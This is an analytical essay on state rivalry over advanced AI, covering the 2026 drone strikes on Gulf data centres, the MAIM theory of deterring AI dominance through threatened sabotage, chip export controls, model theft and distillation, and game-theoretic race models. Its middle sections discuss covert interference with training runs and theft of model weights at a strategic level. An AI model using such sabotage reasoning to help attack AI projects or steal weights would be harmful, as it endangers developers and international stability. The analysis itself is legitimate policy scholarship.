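Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The attacks disrupted roughly 60 Amazon cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* suggests this may have been the first time anyone targeted data centres in a war.

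Iran may not have meant to hit Amazon's facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. It was retaliating for the American and Israeli attacks, and its missiles and drones also struck airports, ports and residential areas, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). The evidence of intent is stronger for another reported strike on Amazon's operations in Bahrain a month later. It came one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened to target American companies, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

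*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports analysts' view that the March attacks signalled a new kind of war in which AI has a growing strategic role. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. The known damage was mostly to ordinary services such as banking, payments and food delivery.

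These attacks show that a much weaker country can put a large data centre out of action with drones. But they weren't preventive attacks on a rival's AI project, and they didn't noticeably slow American AI development. They are also weak evidence of how the United States would respond to such an attack in peacetime, because it was already at war with Iran.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Governments ran the nuclear programmes of the 1940s and 1960s, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Civilian use does not guarantee safety from attack. Osiraq was attacked even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station during the Iran-Iraq War. But an attack on a major AI company could disrupt businesses worldwide, including some in the attacker's own country. In *AI Governance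 to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved in AI as its strategic importance grows, which would make the comparison with nuclear programmes closer.

Knowledge is also easier to move than nuclear material. A country that loses its only reactor can't make plutonium until it builds another, whereas an AI company that loses a data centre could carry on elsewhere. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are still fairly easy to see and sabotage, because training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

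Progress towards a bomb has clearer stages than progress in AI. A state needs a known quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium, and a nuclear test is easy to detect. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer finds that states have attacked enemies they suspected of developing a nuclear option, rather than those about to get the bomb. If governments treated AI the same way, they would strike early, on evidence that could easily be wrong.

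The countries that matter most in AI already have nuclear weapons, so they fall outside Fuhrmann and Kreps's data set. If China took the lead, all three of their predictors would apply, because the United States would face an autocracy that has divergent interests and that it fought in the Korean War. With the United States in the lead, only two apply, because China faces a democracy. But no state has successfully attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival. Fuhrmann lists one attempt, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin.

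In most of these cases, a stronger state considered attacking a weaker rival to stop it from catching up. A state behind in AI would be in the opposite position. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Soviet aircraft could hardly have reached the American nuclear plants, even if Stalin had wanted to attack them. He ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and his spies stole the American design.

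## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it and hope never to do it. Stalin had no such option in 1945, but the United States and China are more vulnerable to each other today, partly because hackers can attack data centres that bombers can't reach. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how that vulnerability could deter a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

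### What MAIM claims

A lagging state has a reason to disable a rival's AI project whether it fears that the rival will dominate it or will lose control of the AI, and it doesn't need to know which is more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that leading states will understand this about one another, so none will dare to bid openly for dominance.

The forms of sabotage they and their commentators discuss run, in rough order of severity, from spying to war:

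- espionage, including the theft of models
- covert interference with a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centres
- physical attacks on data centres or their power supply
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Strategists call a sequence of increasingly severe measures an escalation ladder. Starting with the milder ones gives the rival several chances to stop and lets the attacker learn whether they are enough.

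The proposal is partly a prediction that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and will do it if they have to. It is also a recommendation that states make this arrangement more stable instead of trying to escape it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper didn't make clear which of the two it was defending. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

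The proponents have also described the timing in different ways. Their paper said the world was already approaching such a standoff, while a TIME essay by proponents, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said they expected it to become the default. The second description fits the evidence better. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his own view, David Abecassis asks why states aren't already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. One possible answer is that no government yet believes a rival's project threatens its survival. If so, MAIM is a forecast of what governments will do once they believe it.

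### How the proponents would make it stable

Under MAIM, states would hold regular talks, draw a red line at fully autonomous research, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that the protection looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Later they would add verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS lists further steps for people who want the arrangement to work. Companies could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Governments could forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of each other's work and disrupt it by hacking before they considered missiles.

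A data centre left deliberately vulnerable to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals or to a third country. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience instead. Hendrycks might expect a rival to see a well-protected data centre as a step towards dominance, whereas Mueller would expect it to deter the rival from attacking.

Abecassis argues that the plan for verification is circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state must be able to detect dangerous work before it can threaten to respond to it, and it wants inspections because it can't detect that work. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening targets that aren't clearly connected to dangerous AI, which the other side would regard as blackmail.

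Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with spying and deliberately vague warnings, then make their demands more precise as they learn more. This makes the problem less circular, because spies can learn some things without a rival's consent. But states may still observe each other too poorly for their first threats to be accurate, which is Arnold's main objection.

### Delaney's three premises

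Delaney divides the prediction into three premises and says how likely he thinks each one is. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China lags.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
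| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this process slows AI development by at least six months. That chance is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6) by his own definitions, because the second premise already includes a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down.

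He multiplies the probabilities of the premises, assuming they are largely independent, but he also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. The multiplication is still correct if 60% is the chance that the United States backs down once China has attacked. But people find that chance hard to estimate and may instead estimate how likely the United States is to back down in general, in which case the connection between the premises would change the answer.

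Suppose that China fears disempowerment, and that the American government is equally likely to be cautious or defiant. China can partly tell which kind of government it faces. It attacks a cautious government 90% of the time, and a cautious government backs down after 90% of attacks. For a defiant government, both probabilities are 30%. Each probability averages 60% across the two kinds of government, as in Delaney's estimate. But because China is more likely to attack a government that would back down, the chance that it attacks and the government backs down is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 45%, compared with 36% if the two were independent. Multiplying by the 70% for the first premise gives a final answer of about 32%, rather than 25%.

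The result could also be lower if the premises are connected. Physical attacks are the most likely to cause a long delay, but also the most likely to enrage the American public. If an attack severe enough to satisfy the second premise cut the chance of retreat to 40%, the result would be about 17%.

A more basic difficulty is that Delaney's second premise covers only attacks, although his conclusion also covers threats. Deterrence works best when nobody has to attack. If the United States expected sabotage and decided not to race, the threat would have achieved its purpose, but the second premise would be false because no attack would have taken place. His figure therefore leaves out the cases that supporters of MAIM hope for most.

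### Whether China would fear disempowerment

Delaney would count China as disempowered only if the Chinese Communist Party lost power or China stopped being a great power. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that an American lead would be large enough to cause either. In 2025 they put China only about six months behind, and noted that it could probably steal an American model. Both countries could also protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability.

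Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does all the research. They add that leading AI companies are planning for this, and that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. The two sides could agree about the length of the lead and disagree only about the speed of progress, which determines how much a six-month lead matters.

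Takeoff speed also affects whether China would be afraid in time to act. China may not notice a very fast takeoff soon enough, and in a very slow one the United States may never get far enough ahead to frighten it. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would give China both the motive and the time to respond. That range covers many plausible takeoffs, but someone who expects progress to take decades has much less reason to expect MAIM.

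Chinese leaders would also have to see the danger in these terms. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that analysts in Beijing are as alert to it as those in Washington. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney accepts that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) goes further, treating MAIM as an example of hype about military AI.

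Delaney's 70% is a forecast, and he expects China's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable. The figure looks too high as a description of Chinese opinion today. The main risk is that Chinese leaders change their minds late, which would leave them less time to issue warnings before they felt they had to act.

Russia might have a stronger motive than China because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in this position might even prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore not remove the danger of an attack.

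### Whether sabotage would cause enough delay

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would require much less. They argue that the most advanced AI depends on a limited number of very large data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. The supply of advanced chips also passes through a few firms, and a powerful state could block it for months or years.

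The success of sabotage depends less on the number of targets than on how many the attacker can miss and still stop the project. An attacker might face a country with ten equal data centres and have an independent 80% chance of disabling each. If the dangerous project needs at least five of the ten, the attacker has to disable six, and has about a 97% chance of doing so. If the project can run on any single site, the attacker must disable all ten, and its chance of success falls to 11%. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would therefore become much weaker if better algorithms let a developer do the most important research on a small part of its hardware.

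Abecassis argues that even successful sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Damaging hardware would be difficult to do across all the different machines that companies operate. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, where players act as governments and companies, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players' choices are weak evidence of what real attacks would achieve.

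This objection weakens Delaney's second premise less than it weakens MAIM as a lasting arrangement. The premise requires a delay of only six months, and the attacker could use that time to catch up or negotiate. Hidden damage might also last longer than it first appeared to. If China could make American officials suspect that it had tampered with a model, they might not trust the model with military work even after engineers had declared it clean. China could achieve some of this effect just by claiming to have tampered with the model.

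Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone stopped it could use its new power to block an attack. The threat of sabotage would then no longer deter it, just as the danger became greatest. To avoid this, the lagging state would have to act well before its rival finished, with less evidence that the project was dangerous.

Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to observe and disrupt than automated research. But this would also stop much useful AI, and the leading state would have more to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line.

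### Whether China would dare

Even if China could sabotage an American project, it might decide that the risk was too great. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that this threat might extend to an attack on an AI project. A missile attack would be far more dangerous. According to Delaney, China doesn't seem to have a way to launch a long-range missile at the United States so that Washington would know it carried no nuclear warhead.

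Custom also protects data centres, because governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile attack on a company as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They compare the idea to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance through AI could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

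The self-defence argument is strongest against a project that is visibly out of control, since even the leading state's allies would want it stopped. It is weaker when the attacker is only guessing that its rival wants to dominate others. For example, an American company might be automating its research to make money, and China would have to infer Washington's intentions from the company's work.

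Cyberattacks would depart less from current practice, because states already carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja note that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a military cyber command's normal work. This makes covert sabotage the most likely form of MAIM, but its effects are also the easiest to repair. Delaney's 60% estimate therefore seems reasonable for some kind of serious sabotage, but high for sabotage that delays the United States by at least six months.

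China would also weigh sabotage against stealing American models to catch up. A supporter of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft doesn't slow the leader, and it gives a second state a dangerous system. Delaney notes that China might lack the computing power to keep up even with the same models. That would give China more reason to attack, especially since the commitment problem makes it hard to trust an American promise to respect China's independence.

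### Whether the leader would back down

The last premise matters most for deterrence, because a threat that delays a rival without changing its mind only begins a longer conflict. Rehman and his colleagues ask why a leading state would give up its project to avoid sabotage, when the worst sabotage can do is make it lose that project.

Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Let superintelligence be worth 100 to the leader, stopping be worth 0, and a failed project cost 10 in wasted money. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, then:

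Value of racing = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 100 − 110*p*

The leader is better off stopping only if *p* is above about 91%. Few attackers could be that confident, and the leader would also have to believe that *p* was that high.

The lagging state could lower this threshold by threatening to punish the leader as well as sabotage its project. If the punishment reduced the leader's payoff by 50 whether or not the sabotage worked, racing would be worth 50 − 110*p*, and the leader would stop once *p* passed 45%. Strategists call the threat of sabotage deterrence by denial, because it works by making the attempt likely to fail, and the threat of punishment deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment in the end, which would make it much more likely to lead to war.

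The other way is to leave the leader a valuable alternative to racing. If China threatened only fully automated research, the United States could go on developing AI with people in charge. Suppose this slower path is worth 40 to the United States. It then stops racing when 100 − 110*p* is below 40, or when *p* is above about 55%, and China doesn't have to threaten anything beyond the project itself. This is the best answer to Rehman and his colleagues, and Hendrycks and Khoja come close to making this argument when they say that threats should steer a rival towards less risky methods. It works only if China can tell the two kinds of research apart and the United States believes that China won't sabotage the slower one.

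Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a leader that refused to stop. Such a leader would have to divert a lot of money from research to protection. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal how determined it was, so other states could respond with more confidence. This might slow a bid for dominance that MAIM had failed to deter, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war.

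American leaders would have good reasons to compromise. Delaney points out that the public doesn't prioritize dominance but would prioritize avoiding nuclear war if the danger became real. China could make retreat easier by offering to slow down too. If it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would probably treat the attacks as an attempt to take the lead and escalate.

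Politicians, however, might see any concession as giving in to blackmail. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. A president who wanted to compromise could avoid some of this by saying that the United States was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That would be easier to say before an attack than after one.

People who believe that superintelligence would bring permanent security, and that a rival's would bring ruin, may accept a very high risk to get it first rather than back down. The same belief that makes China's threat credible would therefore make the United States less willing to give in to it. This is a reason to expect that the first and third premises will seldom both hold, unless American leaders fear losing control of their own AI as much as China fears American power. Abecassis thinks uncertainty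 could make leaders more cautious, or could lead them to assume the worst and race.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The two arrangements work very differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Role of force | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
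| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A judgement about a rival's research |
| Repetition | One retaliation would be devastating | The attacker may have to strike again after each recovery |
| Advantage of moving first | Little, while both sides can retaliate | Possibly large, for the saboteur or the developer |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it and forces that survive to strike back. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They argue that a state disrupts a project when it sees a threat, and that the disruption works whether or not the victim learns who was responsible.

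Sabotage can delay a rival's AI project even if the rival never learns who did it. But the escalation ladder is also meant to warn the rival, which works only if the rival knows who is responsible. Suppose China covertly cuts power to a rival's data centre. If the owner suspects a faulty transformer, China gains a little time but communicates nothing. If the owner suspects Russia, it attributes the warning to the wrong country. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to let its rival know who did it, and so gives up the protection of secrecy.

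Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing suspicion and attacks on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr would rather the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make themselves harder to hurt.

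MAIM does share one stabilising feature with MAD. As the same supporter of the proposal observes, sabotaging a rival's project generally wouldn't stop the rival from sabotaging yours. If the two projects were equally valuable, neither side would gain much from such an exchange, though a state that was losing the race might still welcome it.

Delaney adds an example in support of vague thresholds. No rule settles exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone near a NATO country would have to do before NATO shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever respond. However, both sides can track an aircraft on radar, and they can't track automated research that way.

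MAIM could weaken over time because sabotage would have to be repeated. If every successful attack delayed a project by six months, a state that wanted to hold off superintelligence for five years would have to succeed ten times. Even with a 90% chance each time, it would have only about a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. Its chances would probably fall as the victim repaired weaknesses and moved its work. But states can survive a failed attempt at sabotage and learn from it, whereas a single failure of nuclear deterrence could destroy both sides. A lagging state can also carry out a small attack to show that it is serious, which no nuclear power can safely do with nuclear weapons.

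Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states have a better arrangement based on verification. They don't expect it to last as long as MAD. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a closer parallel than MAD but not an encouraging one, since the 2025 strikes didn't end the confrontation. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

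### Whether states should want it

Even if MAIM is a poor prediction of what states will do, they could choose to establish it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war over AI that becomes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown that the threat of sabotage helped to produce, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't resist. People's rankings will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much they think a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China.

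To illustrate the trade-off between the first two considerations, suppose an unrestrained race carries a 20% risk of losing control of superintelligence, a slowdown would cut this to 10%, and the threat of sabotage has a 60% chance of producing the slowdown. The threat then lowers the risk of losing control by six percentage points. If nuclear war and loss of control are equally bad, the threat is worth making only if it adds less than six points to the risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause would estimate a much larger benefit, while someone who thinks developers will succeed without one might see almost no benefit and the same risk of war.

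The choice also affects what a government should do now. A supporter of MAIM would keep data centres exposed and prepare plans for limited sabotage, so that a frightened leader had options short of war. An American who preferred to race would protect the data centres, conceal the project's progress and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe this approach as risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The two approaches undermine each other, because a government that hid and protected its own projects while threatening its rival's would give the rival good reason to think it was racing.

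Delaney finds that research on verification and on controlling AI makes sense under either policy. Verification matters most to MAIM, because a state that can't tell whether its rival has secretly resumed work will be tempted to resume first.

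## Racing, restricting chips and copying the leader

A government that fears a rival's AI project can respond without attacking it. It can speed up its own research, try to keep chips out of the rival's hands, or copy what the rival has built. These options carry less immediate risk than sabotage, but they change how fast both countries develop AI and how much a lagging state stands to lose.

### National projects and the case for racing

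In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US government would fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts and give the project priority for scarce supplies.

A government project to build superintelligence would probably add more through coordination and security than through money. It could pool the chips and researchers of competing companies, speed up permits for power stations, and guard the work like a military secret. Private investors have already promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a venture to build American data centres, while AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's dollars. However, a pooled project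 would be an obvious target, and foreign governments would probably see it as a bid for dominance.

In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission's goal is to apply AI to scientific research at the national laboratories, not to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should race to build superintelligence before an authoritarian rival does. He expects it to give its owner enough military power to dominate every other state, and he doesn't think the United States can count on a rival to hold back. He also argues that a large lead would make the technology safer, because a country two years ahead could spend six months fixing a dangerous system and still finish first, while a country two months ahead couldn't. He wants American laboratories to guard their secrets much more closely,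 since a stolen model would wipe out the lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, then share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

Mateusz, who analysed these arguments for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that supporters of racing often run together:

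- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage
- it would be good for the United States to have that advantage
- the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment
- racing is still its best option once rivals have reacted

Someone can accept the first three claims and still reject the fourth. The commission's report is open to this objection because, as Mateusz recounts, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that it cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. An American crash programme might persuade China to start its own.

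### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, can't sell its Blackwell chips there. But in December 2025, President Trump agreed to let it sell an older chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

Smugglers evade the controls by buying chips for a supposed user in another country and sending them on to China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment that accuses smugglers of using hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for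 Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against both practices. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need American licences for advanced chips, and data centres that use American chips must check their customers more carefully. The rules followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). They were due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's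 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Even perfect enforcement of the rental rules might delay China by only a few months. If its capacity otherwise doubled every year, China would need about five months to make up the loss of a quarter of it, and about seven months to make up the loss of a third.

Enforcement has been far from perfect. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. His claim rests on his own research, which he posted on social media. If he is right, the controls haven't kept the chips away from China's best developers. But those developers must have found Chinese chips a poor substitute, or they would have had little reason to use banned ones. The controls therefore probably slow China down, though by less than their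 supporters hope. DeepSeek's R1 has already shown that better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware.

China can restrict supplies too. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, which its Foreign Ministry called "economic coercion". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needs to negotiate and hold off on new rare earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the chip rules among the threats to better relations.

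Chip controls could also affect safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a preliminary model to work out when a lagging state deploys a dangerous technology too early. A laggard tends not to take that risk if it has little chance of winning or is only moderately hostile to the leader. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind is willing to take it, and the paper compares such a state to a runner who can still win, but only by cheating. The danger to both countries falls if that laggard catches up.

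Chip controls strict enough to put the lead out of China's reach might discourage a race, but leaky controls that delay China by months might keep it close enough to gamble on one. Strict controls also carry a risk of preventive war, which Burdette and Demelash find is more likely when leaders expect a rival's lead to last.

### Taiwan

The United States can restrict the supply of chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Washington therefore needs the cooperation of a few firms and friendly governments.

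The concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan also gives China a way to slow American AI without attacking the United States. If China blockaded Taiwan, American companies would keep the chips they already had but would struggle to get new ones. China's own factories, though less advanced, could keep producing chips, so the gap in computing power would gradually narrow. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which makes the United States less vulnerable, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan.

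Export controls may also weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone. A country that can't buy the best chips loses less if a war destroys the factories that make them. China would still lose much other trade, and a blockade could bring it into a war with the United States, so AI alone seems unlikely to determine whether China acts against Taiwan. AI would matter more if Chinese leaders believed that the next two years of chip production would determine who reached superintelligence first.

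### Copying the leader

A country can stay close behind the leader without making the same discoveries itself. Its companies can download open models, study published methods and hire people who have worked abroad. They can also train their own models on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

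To copy the model itself, a spy would have to steal its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Katzke and Futerman warn that a thief could catch up this way at a tiny fraction of the developer's cost. The developer could isolate its computers from outside networks and watch its staff closely, but these measures cost money and might drive away talented researchers. They would probably also lead it to concentrate its work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

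At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 estimate was about six months. Both estimates describe the recent past and leave out unreleased models.

If China expects to have an equivalent model in seven months, it has much less reason to attack the country that builds the first one. It can also avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. The prospect of catching up becomes less reassuring as progress speeds up and a seven-month lag matters more.

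The follower might even end up ahead of the leader if it used AI better. CNAS (2026) points out that AGI would bring a country power only if it could perform valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which might not be feasible in some cases. A state that spent less on building the first system could spend more on using AI.

The leader also has to decide whether to let its companies rely on a rival's open models. American companies benefit from free Chinese models, but Washington might not want its economy to depend on them. Singh summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers there were worried about American restrictions on their open models.

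Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for any state that races. If its rivals can steal the results, they may keep pace, and the state gains little by racing. If they can't, they have more reason to use force, so theft may help to keep the peace.

### The race as a game

The simplest way to study these incentives is to give each outcome a value. Two states choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If either state races, there is also a probability *r* of a disaster that lowers each state's value by 10.

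| A state's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − 10*r* |
| Race | 4 − 10*r* | 1 − 10*r* |

With no risk of disaster, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1, although each could have had 3 if neither had raced.

Once *r* exceeds 0.1, racing alone is worth less than 3, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival races, the danger already exists, and the state still gets 1 more by racing too. Fear of disaster therefore makes mutual restraint stable, but a race is still possible.

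How much trust restraint requires depends on the danger. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should also hold back when:

*q* > 1 / (10*r*)

At a 15% risk of disaster, a state must be at least 67% confident that its rival won't race before it holds back itself. The required confidence falls to 50% at a 20% risk, and to 20% at a 50% risk. Both governments also have to see the danger. If China put the risk at 30% and the United States put it at 5%, the United States would race, and China, expecting this, would race as well.

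The example assumes that the lagging state adds no danger by joining the race. If its entry raised the chance of disaster by more than ten percentage points, perhaps because the leader cut safety testing in response, it would do better to stay out.

If a state that fell behind could copy the leader well enough to get a payoff of 2 instead of 0, holding back would be a better reply to a racing rival than racing. At a 20% risk of disaster, holding back would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Chip controls have the opposite effect, because they make a copied model less useful and falling behind worse. Denying a rival chips may therefore undermine a government's efforts to slow the race.

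### What more detailed models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes each country's chance of winning in its model. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later.

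If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Whenever either of them accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the greater danger of catastrophe. If its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating when:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the cost, *c*. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by being careful. If *c* is 20, each country does best to be careful if the other is careful, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Abraham and her colleagues call this second case a coordination game, because the countries only need to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

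The model assumes that both countries suffer the loss *c* even if the careful one finishes first. This favours racing, because a country that faces a racer gains no safety by being careful. If they suffered the loss only when an accelerated project won, then with the same numbers a country facing a racer should stay careful once *c* exceeds about 53, because a careful victory would avert the disaster. That would work only if the careful winner could then stop its rival from finishing the dangerous system.

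Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI instead. Let *C* be a country's return when both are careful, and *F* its return when it accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one policy throughout, mutual care is stable when:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

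With *c* at 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the ordinary returns from careful development must exceed those from acceleration by more than 6. If the chance is one in ten, an advantage of about 0.7 is enough. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. It may also be hard at the start, because a company that moves faster might earn more ordinary profit in the meantime, which would give it another reason to race.

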